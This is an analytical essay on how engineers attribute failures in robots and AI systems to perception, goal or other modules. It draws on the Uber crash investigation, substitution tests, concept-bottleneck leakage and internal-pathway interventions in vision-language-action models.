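The logs contain each recorded label and predicted path with its time, and the system reported no sensor failure. They do not show how the faults depended on one another. Given its design, the software might still have predicted a crossing path from the pedestrian's speed if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously, so the missing goal might not have mattered if the labels had been steady and correct. The wrong labels might also have done less harm if the software had kept her history.

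The NTSB's final report leaves it unclear whether the design's omission of jaywalkers helped to cause the false labels. In one passage, the agency writes that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. In its later analysis, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking, and it lists the failure to classify her as a separate reason, so the classifier could have failed by itself.

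The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It did not try to decide whether the car's error was one of goal or perception. It concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. Among the contributing factors, it named Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known limitations, including its trouble with people who cross outside crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

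Uber changed several parts of the system before it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. According to the automation report, the software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and predicted its path from both the label and those positions. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. It also left on Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, which it had previously disabled during automated driving. The final report adds that the software could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, a change the automation report omits.

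The new history rule made the label one piece of evidence among others. Uber could make this change without altering the car's destination or its definition of a collision, which supports treating the old rule as a design limitation.

When the NTSB asked about the effect of these changes, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. The simulation included all these changes at once, along with others Uber had made since the crash, so it does not show how much the classifier, the history rule or the missing goal each contributed to the crash.

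## Whether repairing one module at a time identifies the cause

The substitution test corrects one module at a time, whereas Uber's simulation made every change at once. The result is clear if exactly one correction works, but both may work, or neither may.

### Four outcomes on one kitchen counter

Suppose the counter holds a red bowl 6 cm tall, a mug 10 cm tall and a vase, and the bowl is nearest to the robot. The instruction is "fetch the mug", and the goal is "mug" except where the table lists a different goal. An engineer repairs the detector and reruns the robot, then puts the old detector back and repairs the goal.

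| What is wrong | Detector repaired | Goal repaired | Which repair works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mug and the bowl carry each other's labels | Brings the mug | Brings the bowl | Only the detector repair |
| The goal reads "bowl" | Brings the bowl | Brings the mug | Only the goal repair |
| The mug and the bowl both carry the label "mug" | Brings the mug | Brings the mug, if the goal becomes "mug taller than 8 cm" | Either |
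| The goal reads "bowl", and the mug and the vase carry each other's labels | Brings the bowl | Brings the vase | Neither alone |

When both objects are labeled "mug", the goal matches the instruction and only the bowl's label is false. Rewriting the goal still works even though nothing was wrong with it, because the planner receives each object's measured height along with its label. This differs from the earlier white mug case, where either repair worked because both modules had a fault.

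A defender of modular design can reply that the new goal is a workaround. The test requires a goal that matches the instruction, and nobody asked for a mug taller than 8 cm. The difference would matter with an espresso cup, which the robot would now refuse to fetch. If we allow only true corrections, the goal stays as it was, only the detector repair works, and the test classifies the error as one of perception.

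Without this restriction, nearly every fault would have two repairs. An engineer could compensate for swapped labels on the mug and the bowl by changing the goal to "bowl", or for the goal "bowl" by swapping the labels. With the restriction, though, the test can only confirm that a known fault caused the failure, as with the label "M". It can't determine whether something is a fault. Someone who thinks that goals inherit the detector's mistakes could also dispute which goal is correct. If this detector will always label red bowls "mug", then "mug taller than 8 cm" captures what the person wants better than "mug" does, at least in a house without espresso cups.

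When neither repair works alone, an engineer who tries only single repairs might wrongly conclude that neither module is at fault. With two modules, one more run with both repairs is enough to check whether both need repair. But a system with *n* modules has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of repairs, or 15 for four modules.

### Repairing an image captioner

Most of these difficulties appeared in research on image captioning before robot builders used the test. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied a captioning program with three parts. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in a photograph and scores each one. A language model, without access to the photograph, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one.

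Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct the output of each part. The workers added and removed words, struck out captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten. The program then continued with the corrected output, and workers rated the final captions for 1,000 photographs.

| Part repaired | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
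| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Repairing one module at a time adds 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, or 27.5 in total, while repairing all three together adds 29.1. The closeness of these totals does not establish that nearly every bad caption had one faulty part. A photograph that either of two repairs would fix counts twice in the 27.5, and one that needs two repairs at once does not count in it, so the two kinds could roughly cancel out. We would need the results for each photograph to know how often each outcome occurred.

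The program's designers had expected the detector to be a better target for improvement than the reranker. Repairing the reranker helped most, but this does not show that the reranker made the most mistakes. The workers who repaired it looked at the photograph and chose a good caption, so they could avoid errors that the detector and the language model had made. A repair late in a chain can compensate for faults earlier in it. But this repair could help only when a good caption was available, and for about a fifth of the photographs none of the top ten was satisfactory.

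A captioning system described one photograph as "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although the photograph showed no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of 0.57, the language model had put the word in an odd sentence, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can work out how much each part contributed. Repairing any one of the three parts would presumably have removed the blender from the caption.

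For another photograph, a correct repair made the caption worse. The detector had wrongly listed "computer", and the caption read "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". After workers corrected the list, which included "teddy", "bear", "wearing" and "glasses", the new caption described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so it added a person to wear them. The detector had made a real error even though repairing its output did not improve the caption, so a failed repair does not show that a module worked correctly.

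Two errors can also cancel out in the kitchen. If the detector swaps the labels of the mug and the bowl, and the goal is "bowl", the robot brings the mug. Repairing either module alone makes it bring the bowl. An engineer who installed a better detector would see a new failure and might well blame the detector, although the remaining fault is in the goal.

### Parts without a specification

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, retell both examples and attribute the problem to a missing specification, a rule that determines whether an output is correct for a given input. They compare the captioner with a tax program in which one part computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the deductions part processed its input correctly and the fault is in the income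 part. Repairing a part may expose a hidden bug elsewhere, but it should never make the program less correct.

Nothing comparable settles whether the captioner's language model should have added a person. Its designers wanted it to write plausible captions from imperfect word lists, so inventing an object is acceptable.

A detector has something closer to a specification, since people mostly agree about what counts as a mug. But as Kästner and colleagues point out, engineers expect any learned model to make some wrong predictions and judge it by how often it is right. A detector that is right about 98% of crockery may be as good as its makers promised, and the red bowl may be in the other 2%. One could then blame the planner's designer for relying on a single label.

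Even a full specification does not always identify the cause. Kästner and colleagues give the example of two plugins for blogging software. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it converts the end of the weather tag, and the weather plugin no longer recognises the tag. Each plugin does what its makers intended, and the simplest repair is to reverse their order, which changes neither plugin. A robot could have a similar fault if its detector's label means "mug-like thing" while the same word in its goal means "mug", as a producer theory of content allows.

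### Dividing the blame without correct answers

An engineer can check whether a module's outputs are consistent even when nobody can say what they should have been. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) run a system on an image and on an altered copy, such as one with added fog. In the foggy copy, a detector should find no new objects, keep the same labels and put its boxes in nearly the same places. Chowdhury and D'Souza argue that blaming the first module to break such a rule may be misleading, because an earlier module may have made a subtle error that no rule covers. Their method instead counts how often each module breaks its rules in the runs where at least one module does, and converts the counts into shares of blame.

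They tried this on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds signs and signals and passes them to classifiers that read them. The detector received the largest share under all ten kinds of image corruption they list. This may be partly because the detector runs on every image, whereas a classifier runs only when the detector finds something to read. The counting rule can also count a detector's miss against a classifier, because it adds to a classifier's count when the classifier runs on only one of the two images. That can happen when fog makes the detector miss a sign.

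The method would not find the fault in the kitchen robot. A detector that labels the red bowl "mug" in both clear air and fog is consistent, so it breaks no rule. The method is better suited to occasional errors than to stable ones. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their rules may be incomplete and that their records show observed dependencies, not causal ones.

### Blaming the earliest error

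To find a stable error, an engineer has to compare a module's output with a correct one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, generate correct outputs automatically for agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated homes. Their method, CanTest, divides an agent into four capabilities and gives each an *oracle*, a procedure that supplies or checks the right output:

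- **Perception:** an image-labelling model supplies the expected labels and boxes for the current view.
- **Memory:** a language model compares the agent's description of where it has been with the labels recorded along its route.
- **Planning:** the method compares the agent's planned route with a near-optimal one from a program that has the whole map.
- **Decision:** the method compares the agent's next move with the move that its own plan called for.

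For each error the oracles detect in a failed run, CanTest replaces the faulty output with the oracle's, keeps everything before it, and reruns everything after it. Let δ(C, t) = 1 if correcting capability C at step t turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. CanTest attributes the failure to the pair (C, t) with the smallest t for which δ(C, t) = 1, which is the earliest error whose correction makes the run succeed.

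Chen and colleagues assume that exactly one capability is responsible for each failure. When several repairs work, they choose the one that corrects the earliest error. This is sensible when the first mistake leads to the later ones. For example, an agent that fails to recognise a doorway may then remember the wrong room and plan the wrong route, and it would be odd to blame its planning for the failure.

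The rule is less convincing when two faults are independent. The robot that should fetch the white mug might have a goal that is missing the word "white" and a detector that has labelled the red bowl "mug". The rule attributes the error to the detector if the robot labels the room before it receives the instruction, and to the goal if it receives the instruction first. The two mistakes are the same in both cases, so the attribution depends only on which module ran first. TiPToP's vision-language model writes the labels and the goal in a single query, so for that robot neither would be earlier.

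If no single correction makes the run succeed, no pair has δ(C, t) = 1, so the rule identifies no cause. Yet Chen and colleagues say they can attribute all the failures CanTest finds to specific capabilities.

### What the repair rates establish

Chen and colleagues checked the oracles on three navigation agents. In the failures that CanTest had attributed to a capability, they replaced that capability's output with the oracle's.

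| Capability blamed | Failures repaired, across the three agents |
|---|---|
| Memory | 81.30% to 83.64% |
| Perception | 83.53% to 85.83% |
| Planning | 86.41% to 89.71% |
| Decision | 94.90% to 96.69% |

Chen and colleagues take these rates as evidence that the oracles are accurate. But CanTest attributes a failure to an error only if correcting that error has already turned the failure into a success, so the same correction should work every time. They do not explain why it sometimes failed. Perhaps the two procedures differed in some detail, or the agents behaved partly at random. They suggest that decision errors were easiest to repair because errors in the other three capabilities can spread to later ones.

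The rates show that inserting the oracle's output usually fixes a failed run, but not that the blamed capability was at fault. Suppose an agent looking for the bedroom mistakes a study for it and plans a route to the study. The planning oracle's expert route would still lead to the bedroom, even though the agent's error was in perception. Similarly, the workers who chose captions could avoid the detector's mistakes.

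If correcting one label were enough, the earliest-error rule would still attribute the failure to perception. But the published formula corrects an output at only one step. If the agent made the same mistake at the next step, that repair might fail while the expert's route succeeded, and the failure would be attributed to planning. Stable perception errors are the most likely to be misattributed this way.

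CanTest has no oracle for goals. An agent that misread the instruction and set off for the wrong room would fail the planning check, because its route would differ from the expert's. It would pass the decision check as long as it followed its own plan, so CanTest would probably record the goal error as a planning error. Its finer list of failure types likewise counts "object confusion" as a perception error and a breach of the instruction's constraints as a planning error.

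An oracle for goals seems possible in this setting. A language model writes the test instructions, and its prompt requires it to record the intended room and object each time. If the agent states where it is heading, an engineer could compare that destination with the record. This would work because the prompt also requires the instructions to be as unambiguous as possible. It would be harder with people who do not name what they want.

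### Replacing perception alone

*PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes such requests among its 300 household tasks in five simulated apartments. For instance, an agent that hears "I'm tired" should find a bed. The reference agent has separate modules for perception, memory and planning, and experimenters can replace each one. In the main experiments, perception is perfect because the simulator supplies a list of the visible objects.

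Lim and colleagues varied the perception module on 45 of the tasks, using the language model GPT-5.2 for memory and planning. They either deleted objects at random from the perfect list or used a real vision model to identify what was in view.

| Perception | Tasks completed | Tokens used per task |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 74% | 113,100 |
| 20% of objects dropped | 72% | 108,200 |
| 40% of objects dropped | 64% | 126,600 |
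| Real vision model | 62% | 211,800 |

Lim and colleagues explain that an agent can recover from a random omission by moving closer. The vision model's errors were systematic and tended to affect the objects that mattered most, such as a refrigerator when the task was to fill a container. The difference between 64% and 62% is only about one task in 45, which alone is weak evidence that systematic errors do more harm. But the agent also used about two-thirds more tokens with the vision model than with 40% of objects missing, which makes the explanation more plausible.

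Replacing the vision model with perfect perception is one half of a substitution test. It raised success from 62% to 74%, so better perception made the difference in at least 12% of the tasks. The agent still failed the other 26%, while people failed only 8% of the same tasks. Some of these remaining failures look like goal errors. Lim and colleagues describe agents that respond to "I'm tired" by going to a sofa instead of a bed, although a tired person might be happy with the sofa.

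The other half of the test would be to give the agent the same tasks with the goal spelled out, such as "go to the bed". PRISM has explicit instructions, but for different tasks. GPT-5.2 completed 91.7% of the basic explicit tasks and 72.2% of the tasks where it had to work out what the person wanted. The gap suggests that goal errors are common, but the two sets of tasks may differ in other ways.

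Even with the real vision model, PRISM could not reproduce the case of the red bowl. The vision model names the types of object it sees, and the simulator then supplies the objects in view that actually belong to those types. If the model called a bowl a mug, the agent would receive any real mug in view, or nothing, but never the bowl labeled as a mug. Lim and colleagues accept that this understates the harm a complete vision system would do.

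They also removed parts of the agent altogether. Without a written summary of its progress, the agent completed 38% of the tasks instead of 74%, a larger drop than any change to perception produced. This drop measures how much the agent relies on the summary, not how often the summary is wrong, so it doesn't show that memory causes more failures than perception.

### Where researchers file a wrong object

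In many robotics papers, people classify failures by examining the runs, without repairing anything. When a robot picks the wrong object, the failure can end up in very different categories.

Some papers count a referent error as a failure to see or locate the target. *EPIC-Bench* (2026) measures how much the region a vision-language model selects overlaps with the correct one. It lets the grasp proceed even when the region is wrong, to trace the error's effect on the rest of the task. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) uses the label "perception-grounding failure" for a run in which the system merged a mustard bottle with a mayonnaise bottle in front of it. But the gripper hit the mustard bottle it was supposed to pick up, so this was not a referent error.

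Other papers classify choosing the wrong object as a failure to follow language. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) puts it under "instruction adherence failures", together with choosing the wrong relation or order. *I-FailSense* (2025) discusses an earlier scheme with seven types of failure, of which six are control errors and one, "wrong target object", is a mismatch between the instruction and the action. An end-to-end model passes on no labels that could be checked, so calling the error a failure to follow instructions assumes that the model recognised the objects correctly.

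*Spa-Bench* (2026) makes fewer assumptions because its categories describe what the robot did. It separates "wrong object" from "correct category, wrong instance", so fetching a bowl instead of a mug would fall into a different category from fetching the wrong mug. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) uses the category "semantic confusion" for robots that confuse objects, but it puts failure to localise the target under navigation.

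*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), which covers 70 trials per method on a real robot, comes closer to separating perception errors from goal errors. A detection failure is a false positive or a missed object, a grounding failure matches the instruction to the wrong object, and a grasping failure includes cases where the gripper takes something other than the chosen object. Under this scheme, the red bowl would be a detection failure. But grounding failures were the most common for every method, and that category includes both misreading the scene and misreading the instruction. *FIT-MAC* also uses the term "grounding", calling the case of the bowl next to the ramekin an "upstream grounding error".

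These differences make it hard to compare failure rates between papers. If one paper attributes few failures to perception and another attributes many, they may simply have classified wrong-object errors differently.

### Automated diagnosis

*Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses categories that do separate goal from perception, and tests whether AI models can apply them. It covers 270 failed runs, 163 by agents in simulated homes and 107 by agents operating computers. For each run, the diagnosis gives the earliest error that contributed to the failure, the stage at which it arose and one of nine mechanisms. "Misinterpretation" means the agent got a recorded fact wrong, while "task goal misalignment" means it pursued an objective the task did not set. The red bowl would be a misinterpretation, and a goal that reads "bowl" would probably be a task goal misalignment.

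Two people diagnosed each run separately. A model then reviewed their work, and the two people discussed their differences until they agreed on one answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, with tools for searching the records, did best of the five AI models tested against these answers, scoring 45.51 out of 100 overall. It named the right stage in 52.96% of runs, the right mechanism in 33.33%, and both in 22.59%. It did much better at citing evidence for its diagnosis, scoring 75.71. Part of the shortfall may reflect reasonable disagreement, since the agreed answers were judgements about how to classify an error.

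In 145 of the runs, the annotators needed images to confirm the diagnosis. An agent's written description of an object shows only what it believed, so someone has to check the picture to see whether it was right. The kitchen robot's log has the same limitation, because the entry "mug" looks the same whether the object was a mug or a bowl. Yet when Zhao and colleagues removed all the images from these runs, the best model's accuracy on mechanisms fell only from 36.55% to 28.97%, so it had made limited use of them.

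Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a correct diagnosis helps an agent recover. Five models resumed the failed runs from just before the diagnosed error. They succeeded in 30.89% of attempts when given the error's location and type, and in 31.93% when also given the evidence and an account of what the error had led to. CanTest's repair rates were more than twice as high, but it replaced the faulty output instead of leaving the agent to act on a diagnosis, and it attributed failures only to errors whose correction had already worked.

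An agent can ignore the diagnosis. One agent had to move a plum but moved a plate. Even with a diagnosis of that mistake, it moved the plate again. Another agent failed because it kept trying to pick up a can in the wrong place. With the diagnosis, it went to a different table and found the can, but then put it in a drawer instead of on the counter. If a substitution test had gone the same way, correcting the first error would not have turned failure into success, so CanTest would not have counted that error as a cause. The annotators still had good reason to blame it, because the agent could not have put the can on the counter without first picking it up.

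## Whether built-in modules are necessary or sufficient

An engineer who replaces a detector's output assumes that the detector still does the detecting. But training may shift work from one learned part to another, so that their names no longer reliably describe what they do. A network with no designed detector might still use one internal pathway to locate an object and another to choose where to go. If researchers can trace those pathways, they may not need built-in modules to diagnose a referent error.

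### How joint training changes an interface

Researchers have studied the first possibility in *concept bottleneck models*, which are two-part image classifiers. A concept encoder g scores an image x for each concept on a list, such as "black wings". A label predictor f then predicts the species of bird from those scores. The encoder is like a detector and the scores are like interface labels, although the predictor does not plan.

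Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the encoder learns from images whose concepts people have annotated, and the predictor learns from the annotations. Neither part adapts to the other.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores.
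- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y). L_c penalises errors about the annotated concepts c, L_y penalises errors about the final answer y, and λ sets how much the concepts matter.

Under joint training, scores of 0.8 and 0.95 can both count as "black wings present", so the difference between them can carry information about the species while barely raising L_c. Researchers call such extra information *leakage*. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation *sufficient* if it keeps all the information about a concept, and *minimal* if it contains nothing else. Training on annotated concepts encourages the encoder to produce sufficient representations, but nothing in the formula above encourages minimal ones.

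Parisini and colleagues illustrate leakage with two yes-or-no concepts and an answer that is "yes" whenever either concept is present. They trained one model independently and rounded its scores to 0 or 1 before passing them on, which rules out leakage. Apart from some uncertain cases, its scores for the first concept closely matched the true values. In a jointly trained model with λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01, their distribution looked more like the answer's than the first concept's.

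The same thing could happen in the kitchen if engineers trained a detector and planner together on whether people received their mugs. Suppose the detector learned to score mugs within easy reach at 0.95 and other mugs at 0.8, and the planner learned to prefer objects scored 0.95. If a bowl then scored 0.95, the log would label it "mug", but the planner might be using the score as a sign that the object is easy to reach. A consumer theory of content could count that as part of the score's meaning.

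Leakage also interferes with the substitution test, because correcting a label erases any other information in the score. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model may learn to encode spread in its score for grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade. In a robot with the same problem, the task might still fail after an engineer corrected a false label, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the detector was not at fault.

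*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a leakage test that shuffles the concept annotations among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled annotations contain no information about the images or their classes, so a model that still classifies well must be passing information through its concept layer by other means. The paper reports strong leakage in one earlier design, LF-CBM, whose final part predicts the class from continuous concept scores.

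However, a low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than the concept's true value does. In a single training run of each design, the standard model scored 0.052, the leakiest design 0.108, and a design called ECBM only 0.002. ECBM scored near zero because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. Similarly, if a planner can see the camera images itself, the detector's labels could show no leakage because the planner doesn't use them.

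### Whether separate training is the remedy

Independent training with rounded scores prevents leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that it lowers performance because the two parts cannot exchange information while they learn. Milder remedies may not prevent leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites a finding that joint training caused significant leakage even when researchers had explicitly removed the correlations between concepts.

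*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is worth having. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that must identify reptiles without the concept "scales" will do badly unless the missing information leaks through. In a test on bird photographs, shortening the list hurt independently trained models more than it hurt models that allowed more leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training a model to answer well when people supply all the true concepts, and argues that such a model can leak and still respond properly to corrections.

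If that is right, leakage need not ruin the substitution test, which requires only that corrections have their proper effect. But Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage measures strongly predicted differences in how models performed under corrections, so an engineer cannot assume that corrections will have that effect. Even if they do, the engineer cannot learn from them what an uncorrected score meant. The problem does not arise when a robot's builders use a ready-made detector and write the planner by hand, because neither part adapted to the other.

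### Modules that do each other's work

In a concept bottleneck model, the danger is that a label carries too much. With more modules, one module may also take over another's job, as Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, found. They studied *neural module networks*, which answer a question by running a short program made of learned modules. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against two photographs, the program is

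equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

The *find* module should mark every dog, and *filter* should keep the black ones. In one example, the network correctly classified the sentence as false, but *find* had failed to mark one of the dogs. Subramanian and colleagues explain that *find* was doing part of *filter*'s job. Someone who read the program and its outputs would naturally conclude that the network had missed a dog.

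To measure how common this was, experts marked the correct output of every module in 536 examples. Subramanian and colleagues scored each network's *faithfulness*, the agreement between its modules' outputs and the experts' marks, from 0 to 1. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the networks had to choose among boxes that a separate object detector proposed.

| Network | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
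|---|---|---|
| Trained on final answers, flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Trained on final answers, restricted counting module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting module, *find* and *filter* pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module given its words out of context | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counting module had access to visual features, so it could count dogs correctly even when *find* marked the wrong boxes. The restricted one received only the boxes and their probabilities, so the earlier modules had to do more of their own work. Pretraining used questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and the correct boxes to train *find* and *filter* on their intended tasks. The last change removed a subtler kind of leakage. Language models represent a word partly by its neighbours, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include redness, and *find*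 may then select only red cars.

The network with the most correct answers was therefore the one whose modules' behavior least matched their names. The best compromise was 2.5 percentage points less accurate and still had a faithfulness of only 0.47. But in a similar experiment on questions about written passages, supervising some modules' outputs made them more faithful without reducing accuracy.

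But a low faithfulness score does not prove that a module performs a different task from the one intended. In the error analysis, *find* averaged 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, which are rarer. It presumably performs the right task in both cases but is bad at detecting safety pins. Deciding whether *find* performs the wrong task or performs the right one badly is much like deciding between a goal error and a perception error, but within a single module.

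Robotics researchers have also compared separate and joint training, though they usually measure task success rather than faithfulness. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language-action models that join a vision-language model to an *action expert*, a network that produces the movements. In simulated tasks with unfamiliar objects, training both parts jointly from the start gave a 56% success rate. Shielding the vision-language model from the action expert's training signal raised this only to 58%. When the action expert first learned from images and movements without any language, success rose to 74% with the shield and 84% with joint training. As with *find* and *filter*, a part that had already learned its own task seems to have benefited from later training with the rest.

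### Two shortcuts in networks without a detector

Zhang and colleagues' study of vision-language-action models is the best evidence on whether a diagnosis needs built-in modules. It builds on a benchmark that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LIBERO-PRO*. Three such models succeeded in over 90% of tasks on the original benchmark, where the test scenes nearly matched the training scenes. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects or changed the task, success rates fell nearly to zero, although π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of one set of tasks.

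In one failure, an arm told to pick up the salad dressing grasped a can of alphabet soup that stood in its place. When the experimenters removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm closed on empty air. An instruction made of random letters produced almost the same movement as the real one. Zhou and colleagues attribute these results to rote memorisation of movements and layouts.

Zhang and colleagues show that this description covers at least two different faults: an arm may follow the scene, or it may follow the instruction without looking. Moving the requested object can't distinguish them, because both faults would send the arm to the object's old place. The team therefore also left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. In this test, an arm that follows the scene should go where it always goes in that scene, while one that follows the instruction without looking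 should go where the newly requested object stood in training. The table shows where each arm first closed its gripper.

| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 167 of 200 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 3 of 200 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 of 200 | 197 | 0 |
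| π0.5 | 36 of 200 | 157 | 2 |

The first three models take what Zhang and colleagues call a *scene shortcut*, and the last three take an *instruction shortcut*. Hardly any arm reached the requested object, but the instruction clearly affected the π models and barely affected OpenVLA-OFT or TurboVLA.

Xu and colleagues offer an explanation of why training produces the scene shortcut. Let a be the action, v what the camera sees and ℓ the instruction, and let H measure uncertainty. The most that the instruction can improve the prediction of the action is

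H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

If each training scene nearly always comes with the same instruction, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, and a network that ignores language loses almost nothing. The same reasoning seems to explain the instruction shortcut, because if the soup always stands in the same place in training, the word "soup" nearly determines where to reach, and looking for the can adds little. Zhang and colleagues similarly point out that finding an object and recalling its usual place lead to the same movement in familiar scenes.

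### Cutting the routes inside π0.5

These networks process images, instructions and actions as small pieces called *tokens*. In π0.5, information from the instruction can reach the action tokens through the image tokens, which is the *grounding pathway*, or directly, which is the *direct pathway*. Zhang and colleagues blocked each pathway alone and both together, and counted how often the arm still went to the object's old place. Each row of the table covers 200 episodes.

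| Route blocked | Closed on the moved object | Closed at its old place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 |
| Grounding | 0 | 112 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 |
| Both | 4 | 86 |

The last row shows that the extra successes disappear when the grounding pathway is blocked too, which rules out the explanation that blocking the direct route merely makes the arm wander and sometimes hit the right object. Blocking only the object's name from reaching the image tokens also reduced the count to 0, so the pathway's effect depends on the name. In familiar scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests do not expose the shortcut.

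Zhang and colleagues then turned the cuts into a correction. Let v now be the adjustment that the network makes to its planned movement at each step of generating it. Subtracting the adjustment it would make without the grounding pathway gives that pathway's contribution, v_g, and the same calculation for the direct pathway gives v_d. The corrected adjustment is

v + a·v_g − b·v_d,

with a = 5 and b = 1. This removes the direct pathway's contribution and adds five times the grounding pathway's contribution. The correction involves no retraining, and nobody tells the robot where the object is.

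Over 500 episodes with moved objects, the correction raised the rate at which the arm reached the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the rate at which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues chose a and b partly on episodes that they also used in the evaluation. On episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with these, the rate of reaching the right object still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

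The gains varied greatly between objects. With the correction, the arm reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from 0, but it still never reached the moved barbecue sauce. The older π0 reached the right object in only 6 of 500 episodes with the correction, up from 0.

So researchers can separate the influences on a wrong movement without a designed detector or a readable label. They also don't need the correct outputs that CanTest requires, because they can block a route without knowing what it should have carried. But π0.5's designers gave it separate tokens for images, words and actions, and Zhang and colleagues used those divisions to choose which routes to block. Their results are evidence against the need for an interface label, but some built-in structure may still be necessary.

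### What kind of error π0.5 makes

When π0.5 reaches for the soup's old place, a pure perception error seems unlikely, at least for objects such as the milk. The correction uses only information already in the network, and it sent the arm to the milk 46 times out of 50, so the network almost certainly had some information about where the milk was. The barbecue sauce may be different, because attention from its name was not much stronger on the sauce than on other objects.

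Attention alone would be weak support for this conclusion. In π0.5, attention from an object's name to the moved object averaged 6.4 times the level for the whole image when the instruction named that object, and 1.3 times when it named something else. This shows which part of the image the network draws on, but not what information it takes from there. Espinosa Zarlenga cites several studies which found that attention weights do not generally reflect faithfully how a model reaches its decision. For example, in Zhang and colleagues' own results, blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches, yet the action tokens' attention to the moved object hardly changed.

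Two other findings support the claim that π0.5 locates objects. The cuts changed what the arm did, and swapping one object's name for another changed the image tokens on the named objects more than those elsewhere. In π0, the same swap changed the named objects' tokens less than the rest. Still, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cuts do not fully separate the two influences. The instruction tokens that feed the direct route already carry information from the image, and the image tokens may also contain something that draws the arm to the old place.

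If the robot has located the soup, one could say that it has the wrong goal: to pick up whatever stands where the soup used to be. The instruction selects the destination, and the arm competently grasps the object there. In an experiment with orange juice that fits this reading, Zhang and colleagues gave the image tokens the normal instruction and the action tokens an instruction for a second object. The arm went to where the second object used to be in 16 of 50 episodes, and never did so when the action tokens received the normal instruction or none. The direct route seems to carry something like a destination.

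But it could also carry a movement habit. In training, each instruction came with much the same movement, so replaying that movement and aiming for the place would usually bring the arm to the same spot. The arm that closed on empty air in Zhou and colleagues' experiment seems more likely to have been replaying a movement than aiming for anything. The way success depends on distance also suggests habit. When Zhang and colleagues moved objects and left their old places empty, π0 reached none of those moved more than 20 cm but 42.5% of those moved less, even though its attention from an object's name does not follow the object. They suggest that the camera may help the arm refine the end of a familiar movement without redirecting it across the table.

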